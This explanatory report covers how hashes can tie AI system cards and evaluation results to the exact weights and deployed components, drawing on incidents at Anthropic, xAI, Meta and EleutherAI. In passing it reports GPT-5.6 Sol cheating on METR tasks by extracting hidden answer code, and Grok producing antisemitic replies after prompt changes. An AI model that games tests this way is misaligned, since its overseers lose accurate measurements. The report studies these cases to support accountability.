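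Sentry can record a hash for every layer of the model as well as one for the whole model. The whole-model hash shows that something changed but not where, while the layer hashes show which layers changed. If a developer retrains only the last few layers, the hashes of the other layers stay the same, so an auditor can confirm that the developer didn't change those layers. A layer's hash doesn't show whether one number in the layer changed or all of them.

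Layer hashes make the record larger. For ResNet152, an image model with 932 layers, the record grows from 558 bytes to 294 KB, which is still tiny compared with the model. Layer hashes are also usually slower to compute, because the GPU can do less work in parallel.

Gan and Ghodsi confirmed that four types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical hashes, so an auditor does not need the same hardware as the developer. The largest model they tested fitted easily on one GPU with 48 GB of memory, but the 140 GB example would need several. Gan and Ghodsi also assume that the people who sign and verify the model are honest and that their machines are secure. This assumption is reasonable for a company checking a download but not for a customer who doubts the provider.

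### Same weights, different hashes

Any computer can hash a file with standard tools. The drawback for documentation is that a file contains more than weights, so its hash can change even when the weights stay the same. A safetensors file, for example, begins with a header that lists the name, shape and position of each tensor (a block of numbers, such as the weights of one layer). Adding a comment to the header changes the hash, as does saving the model as fourteen files instead of seven or converting it to another format.

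A developer can instead hash the tensors. A program loads the model, sorts the tensors by name and passes each one's name, shape, number format and values to the hash function in that order. The resulting hash does not depend on how the developer arranged the files.

| Change | Hashes of the weight files | Hash of the manifest | Hash of the tensors in a fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a weight file | Same | Different | Same |
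| Edit a comment in the file header | Different | Different | Same |
| Split the weights into more files | Different | Different | Same |
| Convert to another file format, same numbers | Different | Different | Same |
| Store 16-bit numbers in 32 bits | Different | Different | Different |
| Lower the precision | Different | Different | Different |
| Train the model further | Different | Different | Different |

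Tensor hashes need more detailed rules than file hashes. Storing 16-bit numbers in 32 bits preserves their values but changes the bytes and therefore the hash. Conversion tools may rename tensors or store a shared tensor twice.

A hash that leaves out names and shapes can be the same for two different models. For example, the same twelve numbers can form a 3-by-4 matrix or a 2-by-6 matrix, which would do different things in a model. In Gan and Ghodsi's published algorithms, Sentry hashes only the values, in the order the program lists the layers, so a separate hash has to cover the model's architecture.

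Matching file hashes guarantee matching weights only if the same program, or one that follows the same strict rules, reads the files. Trail of Bits warned that an attacker could build a safetensors file that was also valid in a second format, so that two programs would read different models from the same file, with the same hash. A tensor hash would reveal the difference if the program computing it read the file in the same way as the program serving the model.

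The two methods work well together because the file hashes let anyone check a download without special software, and the tensor hash shows whether a new set of files contains new weights. If a provider's file hashes changed in September but its tensor hash did not, the provider repackaged the model without changing the weights tested in March.

### The Pythia-2.8B checkpoints

The mislabelled Pythia-2.8B model shows why the choice of what to compare matters. Its developer, EleutherAI, trained a "standard" version of each Pythia model on a large text collection called the Pile and a "deduped" version on the same collection with duplicates removed. It published checkpoints (intermediate versions saved during training) for both.

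Li (2026), in *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, traced Pythia 2.8b through five generations of repositories. Li found no problems in the first two. In the third, every checkpoint of both the standard and deduped versions was a copy of the final checkpoint from the earlier generations. In the fourth, the deduped version was sound, but all the standard checkpoints were identical to one another.

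The fifth generation, which most people download, had two faults under the same labels. In the standard version, the weights stored as a single file had the fourth generation's fault, while those split over several files were copies of the deduped model at the same training step. A researcher who asked for the standard model at a given step could therefore get either of two wrong sets of weights, depending on which file format the software loaded. The conversion between formats had looked routine, and a reader would normally expect both formats to contain the same numbers.

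To catch such errors, *Lagged Coupling* required that no two checkpoints of the same model version have the same weight hash. Training changes the weights at every step, so equal hashes mean someone has copied a file. File sizes could not have revealed the problem, and all the files loaded normally.

The rule works on the single files, which were the same at every step, but it would not be enough for the split files. Those changed from step to step, as they should, and only comparing them with the deduped version revealed the fault. A developer that records hashes should therefore compare each new hash with every hash it has recorded, across all model names.

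EleutherAI was fixing the files when Li published the findings. Nobody has suggested bad intent, and the case is useful partly because an honest developer published the wrong weights under a correct-looking name for several generations.

### Similarity fingerprints

Li also found that the repeated checkpoint in the fourth generation was nearly identical to the final deduped model, a similarity that hashes could not have shown. Li measured this with cosine similarity, which treats all the weights of a model as one long list of numbers and is 1 when two lists point in exactly the same direction. The similarity was above 0.99, compared with about 0.45 between the sound standard and deduped versions.

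Even very similar models may not be identical. Li retrained Pythia-2.8B from its published starting point with the original software versions, and the best result had a cosine similarity of 0.999994 to the published checkpoint. It was not an exact match, probably because using a different number of GPUs changes the order in which numbers are added and therefore how they are rounded. A developer that loses its weight files can't expect to recreate them, or their hash, by training again.

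Cisco has built a tool around this kind of comparison. According to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage*, the Model Provenance Kit estimates whether two models have a common origin. It first compares their architectures. If that doesn't settle the matter, it calculates five measures from the weights:

- how the numerical representations of words relate to one another
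- how large those representations are
- the values in the small layers that keep the model's internal numbers in range
- how the size of the weights varies from layer to layer
- how closely a sample of the weights matches directly

The tool combines these into a score between 0 and 1, and Cisco set the threshold for a common origin at 0.70. In a test on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 unrelated, the tool classified 96.4% correctly. It detected the common origin whenever a model had only been trained further or stored at lower precision. The four errors involved extreme changes, such as shrinking a model from twelve layers to four.

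This makes the tool unsuitable for checking whether documentation matches a model. If a provider trained its March model further and served the result in September, the tool would correctly report that the two were related, but the test results in the March model card would still be for a different version. The tool might not even examine the weights, because its first stage classifies models with identical architecture specifications as related.

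After a hash has changed, fingerprints can help an auditor with access to both sets of weights tell whether the new model descends from the old one or is unrelated to it. They can also be used to test a claim in a model card that the developer trained the model from scratch.

### What the hash of secret weights reveals

A company that keeps its weights secret can still publish their hash, because nobody can work back from the hash to the weights. A 32-byte hash can't contain 140 GB of information, and NIST rates SHA-256 at 256 bits of security against attempts to find any file that matches a given hash.

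A published hash lets people confirm a guess about which weights a provider is using. Someone with a stolen copy of the weights could prove it was genuine by showing that its hash matched the published one. If a provider sold an unmodified open model under its own brand, anyone could discover this by comparing the provider's published hash with the open model's, as long as both were computed the same way.

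A series of published hashes also shows how often the provider changes its weights and whether two products use the same weights. Competitors could learn from this, but customers need the same information to detect an undocumented update.

More detailed hash records reveal more about the model. A manifest can show how many files there are and what they are called. Layer hashes show how many layers the model has, which of them an update changed, and whether any are identical to layers in an open model. The values of very small tensors can even be guessed from their hashes. A tensor that consists of a single 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible values, and a laptop could hash them all in well under a second. A provider that wants to limit disclosure can publish only the hash of the whole model and show the detailed record to auditors.

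The provider can also add a long random number to the weights before hashing them and keep that number secret. This prevents outsiders from testing guesses about the weights, but the provider still can't switch to other weights without changing the hash. Systems for proving individual answers also use this technique, which is a simple form of commitment. However, outsiders can compare two such hashes only if the provider used the same random number for both. If it chose a new number in September, the hash would change even if the weights had stayed the same since March.

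## Changes that a hash of the weights does not register

The third premise is that the hash covers whatever determines the model's behaviour, but a hash of the weights alone doesn't. For example, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the two products have the same weights, so their weight hashes would match. Fable 5, the version for general use, has extra safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding tasks in a command-line environment, Mythos 5 scored 88% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, a safeguard stopped the model, and an older one, Claude Opus 4.8, did the rest of the task.

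The size of the gap depends on the task. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, the scores were 80.3% and 80%. For HealthBench, Anthropic gives only Mythos 5's score, 62.7%. A firm that builds clinic software on Fable 5 would know that a model with the same weights scored this, but not how often Fable 5's biology safeguard would stop the model from answering a medical question.

### Components outside the weight files

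| Component | What it does | A change that alters answers but not the weight files |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Cuts text into the units the model reads | The same sentence reaches the model as different units |
| Chat template | Adds markers that separate instructions, questions and answers | A missing marker makes the model misread who wrote what |
| Adapter | Adds a small set of extra weights to the main ones | The provider loads a newly trained adapter |
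| Numerical precision | Sets how exactly the server represents the weights | The server rounds 16-bit numbers to 8 bits as it loads them |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions | The provider adds a sentence |
| Safety classifier | Checks requests or answers for forbidden topics | A lower threshold blocks more requests |
| Retrieval | Fetches documents for the model to read | A new page appears among the search results |
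| Tools | Let the model run other programs | The provider removes web search |
| Routing | Chooses the model or server for each request | Short questions go to a smaller model |
| Reasoning budget | Limits how long the model works before it answers | The provider lowers the default |
| Serving software | Runs the model and selects each word | A new version selects words differently |

The tokenizer and chat template usually come in the same folder as the weights, so a manifest of that folder covers them. Most of the other components are settings, programs or data stored elsewhere. Precision is a borderline case. If the server rounds the weights while loading them, the hash of the file on disk doesn't change, but Sentry, which hashes the weights in GPU memory, would produce a different hash.

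Even a single setting can substantially change how a model behaves. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, notes that xAI's Grok 4 Fast uses the same weights with and without step-by-step reasoning, which is switched on or off by a parameter in the request. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that in March 2026 the company lowered its programming tool's default reasoning effort from high to medium so that users would wait less. Users complained that the tool seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. Customers who called the same models through the API were unaffected, because the default was set in the tool.

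On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to the tool's system prompt that limited most final answers to 100 words. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. A broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction after four days.

Companies that host the same model can also run it with different filters. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's GPT-5 models by default, while OpenAI's own API does not.

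When a model uses retrieval, its answers can change even if the provider changes nothing. In July 2025, xAI found that Grok 4, which has no surname, searched the internet when a user asked for its surname. Willison (2025) reports that the search turned up a viral joke in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", with "undesirable results". The answers changed because of new web pages that xAI did not control.

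### Anthropic's server bugs

In August and September 2025, three overlapping bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problem to infrastructure alone and mentions no change to the weights.

The first bug, which began on August 5, sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It initially affected 0.8% of requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased the errors, which peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests during one hour on August 31. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had many bad answers and others none. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the long-input servers used the same weight files. Even if the files were different, every server could have had the correct hash for its own files, and only a record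 of which server answered would have revealed the mistake.

The second bug came from a faulty setting on Google's TPU chips, one of three kinds of processor that run Claude. The error occasionally made very unlikely words likely, so a user who asked a question in English might see Thai characters in the middle of the answer.

The third involved numerical precision. Claude calculates the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word) in 16-bit numbers, but the TPU software carried out some of the steps in 32 bits. Two steps could then give different results for which token was most likely, and the software sometimes dropped that token. Anthropic had used a workaround since December 2024. In late August it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which exposed another fault in a fast, approximate search for the most likely tokens. The search sometimes returned completely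 wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Users began to complain in early August, and Anthropic opened an investigation late that month. By September 9, five weeks after the first bug began, it had described two of the bugs on its status page, as Willison noted at the time in *Anthropic status* (2025). On September 12, Anthropic added to its status report, *Model output quality* (2025), that the second bug also affected the Opus 3 model. It published the full postmortem on September 17.

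Anthropic's regular tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Engineers also had no clear way to connect the complaints to particular changes. A dated list of component hashes would have narrowed the search, at least for outsiders, who had no access to Anthropic's internal records. It might also have shown whether the new token-selection code was released on August 25 or August 26, since the postmortem gives both dates.

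### Grok's system prompt

xAI's chatbot Grok replies to posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, somebody changed its system prompt without permission. According to xAI's statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began making claims about violence against white people in South Africa.

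xAI explained the cause on May 16, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The person responsible had got around the company's review process, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports. xAI promised stricter reviews and began publishing Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the public could comment on every change.

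Less than two months later, the published prompts did not show a much more serious change. At about 11 p.m. on July 7, an update to the software around Grok restored old instructions. One told Grok not to be afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok praised Hitler and produced other antisemitic replies. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

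xAI published its account on the night of July 11. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) explains how the company had found the responsible lines, by experimenting with the instructions and removing some of them. The statement, also quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), called the cause "independent of the underlying language model".

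On July 10, before xAI's explanation, Willison blamed a different instruction. Willison later discovered that the line about political correctness had never appeared in the published prompts. xAI updated the public files by hand, so they could differ from what Grok received. A hash of the published prompt would have stayed the same throughout the incident. A useful hash must cover the complete text that the software assembles and sends to the model.

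xAI was probably right that the language model had not changed, but this doesn't mean that the weights played no part. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, objected that a small change to the system prompt can't push other models into Nazism. A prompt's effect depends on the weights that respond to it, so a test of one combination says little about another.

xAI kept publishing its prompts. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) listed prompts for several Grok products, including text that xAI adds to requests through its API. The institute found no such transparency for the leading systems of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

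### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes at length from the original system card, which described a safeguard against requests for help in building the most advanced language models. When a request triggered the safeguard, Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively, and the user would not be told.

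Anthropic listed three possible methods for the safeguard: modifying the prompt, adding "steering vectors" (numbers that shift the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction), or using parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which typically means an adapter. None of these requires changing the main weight files. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Anthropic apologised the next day and said it would make the safeguard visible. In a statement quoted by Willison, it explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because users can probe them for weaknesses, and that invisible ones had allowed a quick release with few false alarms.

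Flagged requests in Anthropic's apps now go to an Opus model, and the user sees a notice. The API refuses flagged requests by default and gives a reason. On June 11, Anthropic revised the card and listed the changes at the front. The revised card omits the original description, apart from a brief mention that the first version involved "runtime modification" of Claude's capabilities.

Anthropic disclosed the safeguard at launch, although in one paragraph of a 319-page document. But a user who got a poor answer could not tell whether the safeguard had caused it. Hashing every component wouldn't have helped, because the classifier and the rule for weakening answers were part of the system from the start, so the hashes would have been the same for ordinary and weakened answers. Telling them apart requires a record attached to each answer, such as the notice Anthropic introduced.

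*Notes on Inference Integrity*, by the research organisation Forethought, points out that a company could secretly use the same technique against a political group or a single person. Forethought proposes that AI companies promise not to do this and publish a "system spec" that describes how the whole deployed system should behave.

### A manifest for the whole system

Extending the manifest from the model's files to the whole deployed system makes changes outside the weights detectable. The extended manifest contains one hash for each component and a single root hash for the whole list.

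Suppose a provider records six components in March and again in September. The hashes here are invented and shortened to six characters:

| Component | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7c1e90 | 7c1e90 |
| Tokenizer and chat template | 04b9d3 | 04b9d3 |
| System prompt | e5a27f | 91f60c |
| Safety classifier | b83d15 | b83d15 |
| Routing rules | 2f6ac8 | 2f6ac8 |
| Serving software | d07e4b | d07e4b |
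| **Root (hash of the list)** | **3d80f1** | **c42795** |

An auditor compares the roots. They differ, so something in the system has changed. The auditor then asks for both lists, confirms that each one produces its published root, and compares them line by line. Only the system prompt has changed. If the provider hands over the two prompts, the auditor can hash them to confirm that they match the lists, then read what is new. The firm with the clinic software would know that the March health scores came from the same weights, but that somebody should repeat the test with the new prompt.

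In the Grok case, the entry for the system prompt would have changed on July 7, but the entry for the weights would not have. At Anthropic, the entry for the serving software would have changed in late August. Neither change would have shown that answers had become worse.

The extra hashing takes almost no compute, since most of these components are tiny compared with the weights. Most of the effort goes into finding every component and saving its settings in a consistent form and order.

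A large provider also needs several manifests at once. Claude runs on three kinds of processor, each with its own optimisations, and Anthropic tries new releases on small groups before everyone gets them. Two customers could therefore use the same model at the same time under different manifests. A customer could tell which manifest applied only if the provider returned its root with each answer, and would still have to trust the provider to return the right one.

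### Components that are hard to record

Some components change many times a day. A search index may gain pages every minute, and if the manifest includes it, the root hash will change each time. The provider can instead hash the search program and its settings, and record the hashes of the retrieved pages with each answer. An auditor could then check what the model read, if someone kept copies of the pages. This method would have captured the joke that misled Grok 4, but it takes more work than a single daily hash.

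Some system prompts also vary by user. In 2024, as Willison reported, Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, account name and location, so a hash of the complete prompt would have been different for nearly every user. Hashing a template with blanks for these details solves the problem, as long as the blanks can hold nothing else. If the software can also insert instructions there, a provider could give one user different instructions without changing the template's hash. The manifest should therefore also include the rules for filling the blanks.

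The third objection is secrecy. A provider may not want attackers to read its filters, and Anthropic's point about probing is serious. Publishing a hash doesn't reveal the filter, but it does show when the filter changed, and attackers could infer that the provider had noticed their method. Publishing the hash a few days late would reduce this risk. If a prompt is short and outsiders might guess it, the provider can add a secret random number before hashing, as it can with weights.

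A hash of the system prompt does not let the public judge its content. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* argues for publishing system prompts in full, partly to deter companies from slipping advertisements or political persuasion into answers. If a provider told its chatbot to recommend a sponsor's drug, a hash would show only that the prompt had changed. Publishing the prompt protects the public better where secrecy serves no security purpose, and an auditor can inspect the rest confidentially.

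### Which components to include

A provider could hash everything or only the components that its documentation names. Hashing everything catches changes that nobody expected to matter, such as Anthropic's new code for selecting tokens. However, if the root hash changes with every software patch, customers will soon ignore the changes.

With the shorter list, every changed hash concerns something the documentation describes, so a customer knows which passage to question. But the provider writes the documentation, so it could avoid reporting changes to a component by never mentioning that component.

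A minimum list set by someone else would limit this. Abraham and Bucknall propose that providers log a disclosure, whatever the effect on users, whenever they change certain components, such as system prompts, classifiers, retrieval, routing, tool access, reasoning budgets and tokenizers. Their list would be a good starting point, but it leaves out serving software, where two of Anthropic's three bugs occurred. Whether a particular change also creates a legal duty is a separate matter.

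The best compromise is to publish two roots, one for the documented components and one for the entire system. If only the second changes, customers know that the provider has changed something the documentation doesn't cover. Most can ignore it, but a customer whose results have suddenly become worse can ask the provider which entry changed that day.

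## Tying documents and test results to a hash

The fourth premise is that the developer wrote the documentation about the hashed version. The document must be tied to one hash, which is little more than a clerical task. The test results in the document must also come from the weights with that hash. Whether they do depends on which weights the developer and any outside testers ran, often weeks before the release.

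### Binding in both directions

The simplest link is a line in the system card that gives the hash of the weights. Anyone who reads the card then knows which model it is supposed to describe. But someone who starts from the hash, such as an auditor who finds it in a server log, can't tell which document or edition belongs to it. Anthropic revised the card for Claude Fable 5 two days after it released the model. If the weights stayed the same, a weight hash would have been the same in both editions. A developer could also replace its card with a more flattering one and keep the same hash.

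In two-way binding, the model card contains the hash of the weights, and a separate signed statement lists the hashes of both the weights and the card. If the developer changes even one word of the card, it no longer matches the statement, and the developer has to sign a new statement. The signed statement would be enough by itself, but the hash in the card is still useful because people often share the card without its accompanying files.

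This doesn't work if the card is one of the files covered by the hash it is meant to contain. On Hugging Face, for example, the model card usually sits in the same repository as the weights. If a developer hashes the whole folder and pastes the result into the card, the card changes, and so does the folder's hash. Pasting in the new hash changes it again. The developer would have to find a value that is still correct after it is pasted in. Each candidate has a 1 in 2<sup>256</sup> chance of being correct, so the search is hopeless, and for any given wording of the card there is a 37% chance that no such value exists.

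The developer can avoid the circle by doing things in the right order:

1. Hash the weights and the other model files, but leave out the card.
2. Write this hash into the card and finish the card.
3. Hash the finished card.
4. Put both hashes in a statement, sign it, and store it outside the model files and the card.

The statement is detached, like the signatures in the OpenSSF format for model files, so the developer can later correct a mistake in the card without changing the model's hash.

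### A signed statement, field by field

in-toto, an open-source project for recording how software was made, has a standard format for statements like this. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines four main fields. The example below is for an invented model with the system card it had in March. The hashes are also invented, and shortened to six characters.

| Field | Content in the example | Purpose |
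|---|---|---|
| _type | The identifier of version 1 of the format | Lets software interpret the other fields |
| subject, first entry | Name: model-manifest; SHA-256: 7c1e90 | Identifies the model files |
| subject, second entry | Name: system-card.pdf; SHA-256: a94f02 | Identifies the edition of the card |
| predicateType | An identifier for "this card describes this model" | Specifies what kind of claim the signer is making |
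| predicate | API name: example-2026-03-05; tested weights: 7c1e90; health test: 61%; test date: February 20, 2026 | Gives the details of the claim |

The specification uses the word "digest" for a hash. The developer, or preferably an industry body, would have to define the predicate type for system cards and decide which details such a predicate must include.

The signature is separate from the statement. The documentation of DevGuard, a software security tool, compares the statement to a letter and the signature layer to its envelope. The envelope contains the encoded statement, a label for its format, and one or more signatures, so a developer and an outside evaluator can sign the same statement.

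To use the statement, a customer checks the signature with the developer's public key, hashes their own copy of the card and looks for that hash among the statement's subjects. If both checks succeed, the developer has tied that exact version of the card to the weights with hash 7c1e90. The customer doesn't need the weights to do this.

Software that reads the in-toto format matches subjects only by their hashes, so renaming a model doesn't break the link. A matching hash for the model card doesn't show that the model matches too, so anyone who has both needs to check both. The format also allows several hashes for one subject, made with different hash functions, and treats two sets as matching if any one of the hashes matches. If a statement included an MD5 hash as well as a SHA-256 hash, a forged file with the right MD5 hash could pass. in-toto leaves the two sides to agree on acceptable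 hash functions, and they should accept only SHA-256 or something equally strong.

A developer can also list documents that it doesn't publish, such as the EU's Model Documentation Form, because the statement reveals only their hashes.

### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall measured how close providers come to this kind of link. Their Silent Updates Scorecard covers nine companies that serve their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts (AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate). It has 29 questions on subjects from version names to terms of service, plus four that apply only to hosts.

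One author answered the questions from public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded the source, date and exact passage behind each score. The other then checked whether this evidence, more than 270 entries, supported the scores. Where every provider had scored zero, they searched for a counterexample before accepting the result.

| Finding | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Offers version names or dates in its model identifiers | 9 |
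| Has a public changelog | 8 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Compares the safety of successive versions | 6 |
| Permits outsiders to benchmark its models | 3 |
| Marks safety-relevant changes in its changelog | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1, in part |
| Lets an outsider verify the link from an API answer to an evaluation | 0 |
| Ties its content policy to a model version | 0 |

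The providers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8. The table is more informative than the totals. Cohere came second, for example, even though its terms of use forbid benchmarking. It would be narrowly first by percentage, since two questions about chatbots did not apply to it. Six of the seven hosts scored three out of four. The scoring gives a fixed identifier as much credit as a content hash, so Replicate, the only host that uses content hashes, scored no higher than Amazon.

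Most of these companies test their models and publish a good deal about the results, but they don't say which version the results belong to. OpenAI's 40-page system card for GPT-5, for example, gives safety scores for several variants, which it calls gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. The API offers a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card doesn't connect this name to the variants, which would have taken one more line, so an auditor who calls the snapshot can't tell which scores, if any, apply to it.

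The zero for verification depends on how strictly one reads the question. In the scorecard, the question is whether public information is enough to match a deployed model to a published evaluation. Anthropic comes close to meeting this standard for Claude Opus 4.7, because the system card states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, which has a fixed identifier. In their analysis, however, Abraham and Bucknall require a way to verify that the weights, system prompt and classifiers being served are the ones tested. A signed statement would meet the easier standard, but no document alone can meet the stricter one, which also involves premise 6.

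The scorecard covers only what providers make public. A provider that scored zero may keep a perfect internal record of which weights it tested, and Abraham and Bucknall stress that a low score is not evidence of misconduct. Only one person did the scoring, so it is unknown how often a second rater would have scored differently. Meta's API was open only to selected users for part of the study, which may have lowered its score. Many of the documents date from May 2026 or earlier, so the results don't cover the newest models.

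### Results from versions that nobody released

A card can be wrong about the released model even before the provider updates anything. According to Abraham and Bucknall, some of the dangerous-capability results in the Opus 4.7 card are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including variants without safeguards. Anthropic's general statement that it tested the released snapshot therefore doesn't apply to every number in the card.

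There are good reasons to test versions other than the released one. If even the most capable variant, without its safeguards, can't help someone make a weapon, the released model probably can't either. Testers also can't measure what a model knows if a safeguard blocks every question. Developers want outside testers to start before training ends, because thorough tests take longer than the time between the end of training and the release. In a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey of AI companies, OpenAI said that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates.

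A customer who repeats one of these tests on the released model will probably get a lower score than the card reports. If nobody can tell the results apart, the customer might conclude that the provider has secretly changed the model.

OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, API access to the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and to a "railfree" version, so METR had no weight files to hash. METR then published estimates of the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time (METR, 2026). It reports these estimates for "GPT-5.6 Sol" without assigning them to either version.

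A hash of the weights isn't enough to determine a test result, which also depends on how the test is scored. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. A useful record would therefore include a hash of the test software and scoring rules as well as the hash of the weights.

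It would also give a separate hash for each result. In this invented example, the released weights have the hash 7c1e90:

| Result | Tested weights | Safety classifiers | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | 7c1e90 | On | The released system |
| Software tasks | 7c1e90 | Off | The released weights without part of the system |
| Biology, highest of three variants | 38b2d4 | Off | A model that customers can't use |
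| Early outside test | c05a71 | On | A checkpoint from before the end of training |

The second row shows why a weight hash alone could mislead. "Without safeguards" can mean that the developer switched off a classifier, which leaves the weights unchanged, or that it trained the model to stop refusing, which changes them. Readers can tell these cases apart only if the record also includes the hash of the whole system manifest.

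### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known mismatch between a tested and a released model involved Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), published on April 5, offered Maverick for anyone to download and reported a score of 1417 on LMArena, a leaderboard where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The score belonged to what Meta called an "experimental chat version", not the downloadable model.

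Three days later, LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that the model it submitted, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was customised to suit human preferences. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons, promised to add the downloadable version and tightened its rules. The Decoder (2025) reports that the experimental model's answers in the released comparisons were longer, used more formatting and often included emoticons.

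The downloadable Maverick did far worse when LMArena ranked it. TechEDT's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a user who found it in 32nd place on April 11 and reports that it ranked below older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Meta had partly disclosed the difference. *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, from heise online, acknowledges that the name on the leaderboard included the word "Experimental" and that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. But readers had to notice one adjective in the announcement and guess what it meant. If Meta had published a tensor hash of the tested weights beside the score, anyone who downloaded Maverick could have found the mismatch on the first day.

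LMArena could require such a hash before listing a model. It could check the hash only for models it runs itself, and would have to trust the developer for models it reaches through an API. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one in the provider's public API.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Meta tested 27 private variants on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard before releasing Llama 4, and that favoured companies could withhold scores they didn't like. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with Meta and had complained about its own treatment on the leaderboard, but they disclose this and base the analysis on about two million comparisons.

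Choosing the best-scoring of many variants inflates the score, even if the developer releases that exact variant and reports its hash and score correctly. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest score will be about 20 points above the true value. Singh and colleagues recommend that the leaderboard publish every result permanently. If developers also had to register a hash for each variant before voting began, readers could see how many variants a company had tried and whether the released model was one of them.

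### Who should compute the hash

The developer can compute the hash most easily because it has the weight files. Ideally, its software records the hash automatically at the start of each test. But an evaluator who has only API access can't check that hash. If the developer sends the tests to a different model, by mistake or deliberately, the evaluator will publish accurate results under the wrong hash.

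An evaluator with the weights could compute the hash without the developer's help, but few developers would let such valuable files leave their own machines. The evaluator also couldn't know whether the developer later released the same files.

It is therefore best for the developer and the evaluator to both compute the hash. The developer records it when saving the weights. The evaluator recomputes it on the developer's premises, using its own copy of a standard program, and runs the tests on a server started from the same files. Both then sign one statement. Hashing takes minutes, so the main obstacle is giving the evaluator access to the weights. The statement should also specify how the evaluator knows the hash, because a hash the evaluator computed is much stronger evidence than one the developer reported. An evaluator that tested a model through an API, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol,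 could honestly sign only a statement that the developer reported the hash.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started receiving "employee-like access". According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The models' architecture remains off limits. That restriction need not prevent METR from hashing the models, because a program can hash a file without interpreting it. However, a manifest that lists every tensor's name and shape would reveal much of the architecture Anthropic wants to protect.

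On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations to work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise that assessors will receive resources such as model checkpoints, source code and technical documentation, depending on what each assessment needs. METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, partly by sampling answers from its checkpoints. Hashes would be especially useful for this task because one run can produce many checkpoints with similar names, and people can easily mix them up, as happened with the mislabelled Pythia models.

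Access to checkpoints makes it possible to record hashes but doesn't ensure that anyone does. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details the terms of its six-week pilot, including who pays for the computing and how the two sides settle disputes, but it gives no hash or other exact identifier for the models that Transluce will test. Transluce could still request the hashes, because it can ask for more access during the pilot. It will publish what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed.

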